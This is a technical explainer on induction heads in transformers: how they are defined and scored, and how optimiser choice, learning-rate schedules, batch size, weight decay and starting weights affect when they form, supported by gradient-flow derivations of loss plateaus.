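# How the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay affect when induction heads form

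## Induction heads, and how their formation is timed

An induction head is a part of a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. Models acquire this ability during training, usually in a short burst after a stretch with little progress. The timing depends partly on the optimiser (the rule that changes the network's weights), the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay. Only a few experiments have measured these effects on induction heads directly. Much of the other evidence comes from different tasks or from theory, and does not always apply to induction heads.

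### Two heads in two layers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position in the text. Each layer in turn adds information to these vectors. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger that position's attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies information from each position to the current one in proportion to its weight.

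Take an invented text of four tokens: plum, seven, gate, plum. If the pattern repeats, the next token is "seven". Two heads produce that prediction together:

1. The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at position 2 now records that the token here is "seven" and that the token before it was "plum".
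2. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its query at position 4 from the current token, "plum". Its keys come from the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote to. Only position 2 has "plum" there, so most of the attention goes to position 2.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2 to the output, which raises the probability of "seven".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token (copying). They test both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common phrases doesn't help.

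One layer is not enough for this. An attention score depends on the token at the current position and the token at the attended position, while induction needs the token *before* the attended one. Olsson and colleagues checked the point by changing the architecture. They mixed each key with the key of the previous position,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With the previous-token head's work built in, one-layer models learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise hardly do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

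Real heads are somewhat messier than the three steps above. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing learned attention patterns with idealised ones. Removing the previous-token head increased the loss, and exact previous-token attention reversed 99% of that increase. For the induction head, a simple induction pattern reversed about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens reversed another 10%. Some heads in GPT-2 seem to achieve the same result differently, by shifting a stored position forward by one.

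The weights behind the basic circuit can still be simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of weight space, and observed that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's formation.

### What happens during training

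Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss (the prediction error) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of the loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training at almost every model size. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump, the only place where it was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

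When several things change at once, the timing alone does not establish which causes which. Removing induction heads from small trained models sharply reduces in-context learning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such tests show only that the head is necessary at that checkpoint. They leave open whether its formation caused the ability to develop.

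Olsson and colleagues also did not set out to compare training procedures. They trained each model once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Two settings did change during the small models' runs. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the weight decay dropped at update 4,750, near 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues think neither change triggered the transition. Their case is good for weight decay, because the drop came after the transition. It is weaker for the learning rate, because the rise ended within the range of roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens where the small models went through the transition. Since these models all used the same schedule, comparing them cannot show what a different schedule would have done.

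The data alone do not seem to determine when induction heads form either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to an induction head and found them spread evenly over the whole run, although the induction score jumped. The head kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples between updates 1,400 and 1,500, when the jump took place. The paper's interpretation is that the transition happens once training has passed a critical number of tokens. This cannot hold as a general rule, because that number changes with the batch size.

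### The update rules

Write $\theta$ for the network's weights. The batch size $B$ is the number of text sequences that go into one update. With $C$ tokens per sequence, an update uses $BC$ tokens. The gradient of the loss, averaged over the batch, is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1};x_i).$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves against this gradient, in proportion to it:

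$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

The factor $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. SGD with momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, m_t.$$

If the gradient $g$ stays constant, momentum's weighted sum of gradients approaches $g/(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the momentum coefficient. At the common setting $\mu = 0.9$, the steps become ten times larger than they would be without momentum, so runs with and without momentum are not directly comparable at the same learning rate.

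Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2.$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then divides one by the root of the other:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

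The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. At the first update $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so every weight with a gradient well above $\epsilon$ moves by almost exactly $\eta_1$, whether its gradient is 1 or 0.0001. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, wrongly states that the correction factor of 1,000 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ makes the first step much smaller than intended. That factor cancels the factor of 0.001 already in $v_1$. Adam's first steps are therefore full-sized, and they are based on a single batch's estimate of the gradient.

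Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each update. With plain SGD, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the loss has exactly this effect:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

In Adam the same penalty would enter $g_t$, and the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ would then weaken the decay for weights with large gradients. AdamW keeps the decay outside the division:

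$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Decay now shrinks every weight by the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at each update. With $\eta = 5\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that received no gradient would take about 14,000 updates to halve. An experiment that raises $\eta$ without changing $\lambda$ therefore also strengthens the decay.

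A learning-rate schedule fixes $\eta_t$ for each update. Most schedules begin with warmup, typically a straight climb $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w$ over the first $T_w$ updates. The handbook gives 1 to 5% of training as the usual length. After that the rate may stay constant or fall, often along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right),$$

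where $T$ is the total number of updates.

Some schedules tie these choices together. The original transformer, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets out, used

$$\eta_t = d^{-0.5}\min(t^{-0.5},\; t\,T_w^{-1.5}),$$

with $d$ the width of the model. The peak comes at $t = T_w$ and equals $1/\sqrt{d\,T_w}$. A longer warmup under this formula also means a lower peak, and a change in when the head forms could come from either.

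### The prefix-matching score

To follow a head through training, researchers save copies of the model (checkpoints) and score each one. The usual measure is the prefix-matching score. The tester shows the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row. In the notation of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, slightly simplified, the score of head $h$ is

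$$\mathrm{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_h(i,\; i-n+1),$$

where $\alpha_h(i,j)$ is the attention that the head pays from position $i$ to position $j$. For the sequence plum, seven, gate, plum, seven, gate, $n$ is 3, and the formula averages the attention from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. A perfect induction head scores 1.

The details vary between laboratories. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times, and Aoyama and colleagues show 50 tokens twice. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, also use 50 tokens but divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which raises every score by 2% and hardly affects the measured formation time.

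Chance levels matter more. In *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, Qu and Liu (2026) repeat 10 tokens five times and estimate the chance score at about 0.1. Chance scores are higher in very short contexts. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a model with a 4-token context must score 0.72 to exceed chance at the 1% significance level. With 16 tokens, 0.16 is enough.

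A model's induction score is normally the score of its best head, and which head is best can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head in three models of about a billion active parameters and found that the set of induction heads at formation overlapped with the final set by only about a third. The formation time measured for a model therefore does not apply to every one of its induction heads.

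The prefix-matching score also covers only attention, the first half of the definition. Aoyama and colleagues measured copying separately and found that it rises at about the same time as prefix matching, while the model's accuracy in completing repeated sequences improves slightly later. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained models to label items from labelled examples in the context, a task that needs a different score. They used the attention to the correct label minus the attention to the incorrect one, so their values are not comparable with prefix-matching scores.

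### Fixing the emergence point

The emergence point is the update or token count at which the abrupt rise begins, and researchers use different rules to locate it on the curve. Aoyama and Wilcox take the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) use the slope in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how a language model acquires syntax. Later papers give two conflicting descriptions of their rule, as the point where the slope is greatest and as the point where the slope increases most. Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the flat start, the rise and the levelling-off, and take the point where the first two lines meet.

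Suppose that a run has these invented scores:

| Updates | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The rules then date the same head as follows:

| Rule | Emergence point (updates) |
|---|---|
| Largest increase in slope | 3,000 |
| First knot of the three-line fit | about 3,440 |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 4,000 |
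| Steepest slope | between 4,000 and 5,000 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 5,000 |

None of these rules is wrong, but dates from different rules should not be compared. Checkpoint spacing also adds error. Xu dates induction heads in OLMoE, an openly released model, to 20 billion tokens, but that is the earliest checkpoint its developers published, so the heads may have formed at any time before then.

### Onset, steepness and failure

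A change in training can change when the score starts to rise, change how steeply it rises, or prevent the head from forming. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in the start "shifting" and a change in the slope "slanting". In their experiments, raising the share of text passages containing repeated word pairs made the rise steeper ($\rho = 0.93$) but had no significant effect on when it started. Shorter contexts delayed the start and made the rise less steep, and no head formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

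A threshold cannot separate when a score starts rising from how fast it rises or where it levels off. If two runs' scores both start rising from zero at update 3,000, one by 0.35 per thousand updates and the other half as fast, they cross 0.5 at about 4,430 and 5,860 updates. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives a delay of 1,430 updates, even though both rises began at the same time. If the slower run levels off at 0.45, it never crosses the threshold and counts as having no induction head.

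Failure to form induction heads is the hardest of these outcomes to establish, because a head might have formed with more training. *Phase Space Attention* (2026), which tests a modified form of attention, counts the updates needed to reach 50% accuracy on an induction task. One run had not reached that level after 6,000 updates, but its loss on the task was still falling, from 9.015 to 8.833. The paper records this as "non-emergence" within the budget, not as a run stuck at chance. In the same experiments, a setting that had earlier seemed to rule out induction heads produced them once the learning rate was rescaled. The absence of a head therefore shows only that none formed at the learning rate and training length tried.

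### Updates, tokens and accumulated learning rate

Even with a fixed rule, "earlier" has no single meaning. The horizontal axis can count updates, tokens or the accumulated learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates so far:

$$S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\eta_s.$$

Here are three invented runs, each with a constant learning rate:

| Run | Tokens per update | Learning rate | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence | Accumulated learning rate |
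|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100,000 | 0.001 | 4,000 | 400 million | 4.0 |
| Q | 400,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 800 million | 2.0 |
| R | 100,000 | 0.0003 | 6,000 | 600 million | 1.8 |

Q forms an induction head after the fewest updates, P after the fewest tokens, and R after the least accumulated learning rate. Q has a larger batch than P, so comparing the two would suggest that a larger batch makes the head form sooner when time is measured in updates, but later when it is measured in tokens.

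Each axis suits a different question. Tokens measure how much text the run has consumed and, for a given model and context length, roughly how much computation it has used. Updates count how many times the optimiser has changed the weights. The accumulated learning rate, $S_t$, helps separate the learning rate's effect on the speed of training from its other effects. Under plain SGD with small steps, halving the learning rate mostly makes training follow the same path at half the speed, so the head should appear at the same $S_t$. If it appears at a different $S_t$, the learning rate has affected more than the speed. The correspondence is looser with Adam, because its running averages cover a fixed number of updates whatever the learning rate.

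Qu and Liu use this axis to decide how long to train. They stop at an accumulated learning rate of 3, which takes 50,000 updates at a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, 5,000 at $6\times10^{-4}$ and 500 at $6\times10^{-3}$. A linear warmup over 100 updates to $6\times10^{-4}$ lowers the sum by about 0.03, or 1% of the total. According to *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), linear and half-cosine warmup accumulate the same amount, and a curve that rises quickly at first lowers the sum less.

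Published results show the same reversal as the invented runs. Aoyama and Wilcox trained a two-layer model on batches of 4 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and its induction head appeared at about 64 million tokens, or 15,600 updates. In the Pythia models, an openly released family, they found that induction heads appeared between 1 and 2 billion tokens. Xu lists Pythia's batch size as 2.1 million tokens, which puts that range at about 500 to 1,000 updates. The small model's induction head therefore appeared after at least 15 times fewer tokens but many more updates. The models also differ in size, data and learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size.

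## Why the loss stalls before an induction head forms

An induction head needs several parts of the network to work together, and improving one part lowers the loss very little until the others are in place. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would lower the loss, so early in training all the parts improve slowly and the loss stays on a plateau. For small enough models, the length of this plateau can be calculated.

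### One weight and one attention score

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a single attention layer that has to find one useful token among many. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, where $T$ now stands for the context length. Only the last vector matters, because the correct output is $W^* x_T$ for a fixed matrix $W^*$. The model computes

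$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,x_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}},$$

and has to learn both the matrix $W$ and the attention scores $a_t$. In a real transformer the scores depend on the tokens. Here they are free parameters, one per position.

The matrix starts at zero and the scores start equal, so every position receives $1/T$ of the attention. The useless positions keep equal scores throughout, and $W$ grows only in the direction of $W^*$. Two numbers then describe the whole model:

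- $w$ is the size of $W$ in the direction of $W^*$. With perfect attention its ideal value is $\sqrt d$.
- $a$ is the amount by which the last position's score exceeds the others.

The attention on the useful token is $A = 1/(1+(T-1)e^{-a})$, and the loss, averaged over all possible inputs, is

$$\mathcal L = \frac12\left[\frac{(Aw-\sqrt d)^2}{d} + \frac{(1-A)^2w^2}{d\,(T-1)}\right].$$

The first term is the error on the useful token, and the second is noise from the other tokens. At the start $w=0$ and the loss is ½.

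Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal L$. While attention on the useful token is still small, it gives approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{A}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{A\,w}{\sqrt d}.$$

Both speeds contain $A$, which starts at $1/T$. The second also contains the weight $w$, which starts at zero, so attention cannot improve until $w$ begins to grow. The weight grows slowly because the useful token makes up a small part of what the layer passes on. Once attention and the weight have both grown a little, each makes the other grow faster.

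### The Hessian at the start of training

Close to the starting point, $A \approx (1+a)/T$. Writing $\kappa = 1/(T\sqrt d)$ and keeping only first-order terms gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \kappa\,(1+a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\,w.$$

The same approximation gives the Hessian. Its mixed second derivative is $-\kappa$. The second derivative in $a$ alone is zero, and the one in $w$ alone is $1/(dT)$, which is smaller than $\kappa$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and drops out when $d$ is large:

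$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\kappa \\ -\kappa & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $\pm\kappa$, where $\kappa = 1/(T\sqrt d)$. The loss curves downwards when $w$ and $a$ rise together and upwards when one rises while the other falls, so the model starts near a saddle. The gradient there has size $\kappa$ and points along $w$. It is tiny but not zero, so the model can leave the saddle without a random push.

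The negative eigenvalue sets the speed of the escape. Adding the two equations gives $w+a = e^{\kappa t}-1$, and subtracting them gives $w-a = 1-e^{-\kappa t}$. Together,

$$w = \sinh \kappa t, \qquad a = \cosh \kappa t - 1.$$

Movement along the saddle's downward-curving direction grows by a factor of $e$ every $T\sqrt d$ units of time. A longer context $T$ or a larger dimension $d$ makes the saddle flatter, so the escape takes longer.

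### How long the plateau lasts

To second order, the loss near the start is $\tfrac12 - \kappa w(1+a)$. Inserting the solution and using $\sinh x\cosh x = \tfrac12\sinh 2x$ gives

$$\mathcal L \approx \tfrac12\left(1-\kappa\sinh 2\kappa t\right).$$

Let $t_\varepsilon$ be the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Then $\kappa\sinh 2\kappa t_\varepsilon = \varepsilon$, and so

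$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\varepsilon T\sqrt d\right) \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon T\sqrt d\right).$$

The last step uses the fact that $\operatorname{arcsinh} x$ approaches $\ln 2x$ for large $x$. The paper's appendix correctly includes the 2 inside the logarithm, but the main text omits it.

If $d=64$, $T=512$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, then $T\sqrt d = 4{,}096$ and the escape time is $2{,}048\times\ln 6{,}554$, or about 18,000 units of time. Without the factor of 2 inside the logarithm, it would be about 16,600. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ covers $\eta$ units of time per update, so the formula predicts about 18,000 updates at a learning rate of 1 and 180,000 at 0.1.

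These figures are too high because the formula assumes that the model stays near its starting point, and by the time of an 80% fall it has moved far away. Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the two-number model without that approximation and fitted the time to an 80% fall as $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, which gives about 5,600 units in the example. The linearised formula overestimates this time by a factor of three, although its dependence on $T\sqrt d$ is nearly right.

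The missing ingredient is that attention grows exponentially with the score. While attention is small, $A\approx e^a/T$, and the equations become $dw/dt = \kappa e^a$ and $da/dt = \kappa e^a w$. Dividing one by the other gives $a = w^2/2$. The time needed to reach a given $w$ is then

$$t = T\sqrt d\int_0^{w} e^{-v^2/2}\,dv,$$

which never exceeds $T\sqrt{\pi d/2}$, or about $1.25\,T\sqrt d$. That is 5,100 units in the example, close to the simulations, and the logarithm has disappeared. The same solution shows how little is visible from outside during the plateau:

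| Share of the plateau elapsed | Weight $w$ (ideal value 8) | Attention on the useful token | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.75% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 5% | 3% |

The loss falls almost entirely in the last hundredth of the time. The same two equations hold throughout, but the growth becomes large enough to affect the loss only then.

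Simulations support the calculation. With $T=d=256$, five runs of ordinary SGD with random starting weights, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1 closely followed the two-number model. Changing the data also had the predicted effect. If the useful token appears $b$ times in the context, the eigenvalues become $\pm b/(T\sqrt d)$, so the plateau should be $b$ times shorter, and the simulated plateaus matched this almost exactly. If a fraction $q$ of all sequences share the same useful token, the eigenvalues grow by a factor of $\sqrt{q^2d+(1-q)^2}$, which is about 4 for $d=64$ and $q=0.5$. The simulated plateaus shortened as this formula predicts, even when the loss was measured on data without the repeated token.

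### The three numbers behind an induction head

An induction head is harder to learn than this because it needs two attention patterns in different layers. Muşat and colleagues studied a task in which the model sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to return that item's label. They proved that if all weights start at zero, training stays within 19 dimensions. Rotating all the items and labels together leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must have the same symmetry. As a result, only 19 combinations of weights ever receive a gradient: 3 in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

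Three of these grew large in their experiments, and each has a clear role:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it. This is the previous-token head.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the position that has picked up a matching item. This is the matching step of the induction head.
- $\gamma$ copies the label found there to the output.

Training only these three numbers produced the induction head slightly sooner than training all 19, so the head can form without training the other 16.

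For the three-number model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the numbers always pass ½ in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. For large $N$, and while attention is still weak, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{\gamma\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

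The model learns the output first because it helps even when attention is untrained. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the correct label. Passing on that average is slightly better than predicting nothing, but the correct label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of it, so the gradient is of order $1/N$.

The model learns matching next. This can start before the previous-token head exists because an untrained first layer also averages over all earlier positions, so each label's position already contains a weak signal from the item before it. That signal is of order $1/N$, as is the correct label's share of the second layer's attention. The gradient scales with their product, so it is of order $1/N^2$.

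The previous-token head forms last. Its gradient is proportional to $\beta$, because a clearer signal about the preceding item helps only if the second layer already uses that signal.

Solving these equations gives rough values for the constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The output number $\gamma$ passes ½ after about $0.7N$ units of time. The last equation gives $\alpha\approx\beta^2/2$, the same relation as between $a$ and $w$ in the single-layer model. The same integral then shows that $\beta$ reaches ½ after about $0.96N^2$ units of time and $\alpha$ after about $1.7N^2$. With 100 pairs, the three times are about 70, 9,700 and 17,000. With 200 pairs, the first doubles and the other two roughly quadruple.

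Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed ½, which happens early. With 100 pairs, the last label puts less than 1% of its attention on the item before it when $\alpha=½$. In the approximate equations, attention starts rising sharply only at about $2.5N^2$, or 25,000 units. The time to form an induction head grows as $N^2$ under either definition.

The proofs need strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, and every step uses the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution. The timing theorem also assumes gradient flow, orthogonal inputs, and a final item that always belongs to the last pair. This last condition makes matching easier than usual, because only the last label can then have picked up the right item. The attention layers also use one merged matrix for queries and keys, where a normal transformer has two.

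Zucchet and colleagues tested a similar task on an ordinary four-layer transformer trained with Adam. The number of updates before accuracy reached 5% grew as $N^{2.25}$, fairly close to the quadratic prediction. They suggest the exponent is high because two attention patterns have to develop together. The learning rate may also contribute, since they tuned it separately for each setting and tasks with many pairs needed smaller values. Attention in both layers rose at the same time, with a single drop in the loss. This is consistent with the proved order, because in the three-number model attention also becomes strong in both layers only at the end, although $\beta$ passes ½ well before $\alpha$.

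### Changing the circuit during training

If mutual dependence causes the plateau, supplying some of the parts ready-made should shorten it. Singh and colleagues tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer transformers with two labelled examples in the context. Before the induction head formed, the model had already learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2$. They then trained the model again with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning that from the first update they replaced some of its activations with those a finished circuit would produce. To keep the comparison simple, they left only one second-layer head active.

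| Part supplied from the start | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| None | An abrupt drop, lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Previous-token attention only | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| The previous-token head and copying | A mostly smooth decline |
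| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth exponential decline |

The plateau disappeared only when a single part was left to learn, which suggests that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two. Adding classes of example to the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, whereas adding possible labels slowed copying but not matching.

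A simpler calculation shows why the number of missing parts matters. Suppose that the output is a product of $k$ numbers, all starting at a small value $u_0$, and that the correct product is 1. Under gradient flow each number grows as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^{k-1}\left(1-u^k\right).$$

When a model learns a product of numbers that each start at a small value $u_0$, the plateau depends on how many numbers are multiplied. There is no plateau with one number. With two, growth is exponential at first and the escape takes about $\ln(1/u_0)$, while with three it takes about $1/u_0$. For $u_0=0.01$, these are 4.6 and 100 units of time. The Hessian is less informative with three numbers, because every second derivative is zero at the point where all three are zero, so no negative eigenvalue sets the speed of escape. Singh and colleagues used a version with three vectors to guide their experiments, and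 in that version too, the loss curve became smooth only after they fixed two of the three.

The three-number model suggests why perfect previous-token attention made so little difference. With $\alpha$ already large, the gradient for matching is of order $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$, which saves a great deal of time in a long context but very little with only two pairs. The clamping experiments therefore do not show how much a ready-made previous-token head would help a language model with a context of a thousand tokens.

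In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) changed attention directly in a one-layer transformer that they trained to add neighbouring numbers, modulo 17, in a list of 16. This task needs no induction head, but each output must attend to one or two particular inputs, and the loss has the same plateau. The share of attention on those inputs was already rising between updates 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved.

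They then multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by a constant. A factor of 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it much longer. In another set of runs, they copied the attention weights and embeddings from a finished model and trained only the later layers from scratch, which eliminated the plateau. Copying the feed-forward layer instead, or the embeddings and output layer together, left a long plateau.

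The single-layer model of Zucchet and colleagues predicts a similar asymmetry. With $d=64$ and $T=512$, if attention is perfect from the start, the loss falls by 80% in about 50 units of time, with no plateau. If only the weight is perfect from the start, there is still a plateau of about 512 units, because attention on the useful token has to grow from $1/T$. If neither is, the time is more than 5,000 units. Learning where to attend therefore takes longer than learning the weight, and learning both together takes about ten times as long as learning where to attend alone.

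Some researchers had attributed abrupt learning to small gradients in the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Gopalani and Hu found that the loss still plateaus with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the softmax cannot be the only cause. The plateau was longer with softmax attention.

### Starting weights and competing solutions

The size of the starting weights also affects how long the loss stalls. A normal attention head multiplies a query weight by a key weight, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other. If both start at zero, neither ever changes. Muşat and colleagues avoid this problem by merging the two weights into one.

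Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, kept them separate and started every weight at a small value $\sigma$. Their model has to learn two things at once: an induction head, and a simpler rule that returns the token two places before the current one. The simpler rule depends only on position. Its attention parameter enters the score directly and starts moving at normal speed, so the model learns most of this rule quickly. The query and key weights of the induction head grow exponentially from $\sigma$, and the loss for that part of the task stays on a plateau for a time of order

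$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,T\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{m^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the weight of the simpler rule relative to the induction task, $T$ is the context length, and $m$ measures how strongly the target favours matching tokens. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the logarithm and so roughly doubles the length of the plateau. Raising $r$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau about four times as long, because the induction task then contributes less to the loss and its gradient is weaker.

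This plateau grows in proportion to the context length, whereas Muşat and colleagues found a quadratic dependence. The difference probably comes from the training method. Wang and colleagues train the first layer to completion before starting the second, so the previous-token head is ready before matching begins. That removes one of the two factors of $1/N$ in the gradient for matching. It also forces the previous-token head to form first, whereas in the three-number model it forms last. Real training updates all layers together, so the quadratic result is the better guide to how context length affects the plateau. The logarithm of the starting weights remains relevant because real heads have separate query and key weights.

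The simulations clearly show a sharp drop, but the theorem's bounds do not establish it. They give the same order of magnitude for the time to learn 1% of the induction component and the time to learn 99% of it.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 19-dimensional analysis to a broader class of tasks and to deeper attention-only models. It proves that a model whose weights start in a certain low-dimensional space stays there under gradient descent on the whole data distribution. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the space has 28 dimensions. The proof does not show that a randomly initialised model moves towards this space, although the trained models did so in the experiments.

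Four directions did most of the work in the two-layer model. Three were the familiar $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The fourth stored fixed associations between tokens, which is in-weights learning, and it developed first. It removes the error on every example that a memorised association can answer, and those examples then stop contributing to the induction head's gradient. What remains is a fraction

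$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of the original gradient, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose partner in the context differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the fraction is 19%. Under gradient flow, a constant reduction of that size would make the induction head take about five times as long. It has the same effect as a smaller learning rate, applied only to this circuit.

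A three-layer model can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting values and recorded which circuit formed. The boundary separating the layer 2 and 3 circuit from the other two was sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could change which circuit formed. The other two circuits share a previous-token head in layer 1 and partly reinforce each other, and the boundary between them was gradual.

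The size of the starting weights alone did not determine which circuit formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger value in a part it does not use. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can therefore end with induction heads in different layers. An experiment that compares learning rates or optimisers needs several sets of starting weights for each setting, and it should score every head in the model, not just the one that became an induction head in an earlier run.

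### What gradient flow predicts for the learning rate

Under gradient flow, the network leaves the plateau after a fixed amount of time $t_\varepsilon$, which depends on the model, the data and the starting weights. Plain gradient descent with small steps covers $\eta_s$ units of time at update $s$, so it escapes after $n$ updates, where

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}\eta_s = t_\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = \frac{t_\varepsilon}{\eta}\ \text{ at a constant learning rate}.$$

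The left-hand side is the accumulated learning rate, which should therefore be the same at emergence under every schedule. In the single-layer example, the simulated escape time of 5,600 corresponds to 5,600 updates at a learning rate of 1 and 56,000 at 0.1. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce the 56,000 updates to about 5,600. A linear warmup over 1,000 updates would delay the escape by about 500 updates, since the average learning rate during warmup is half the peak.

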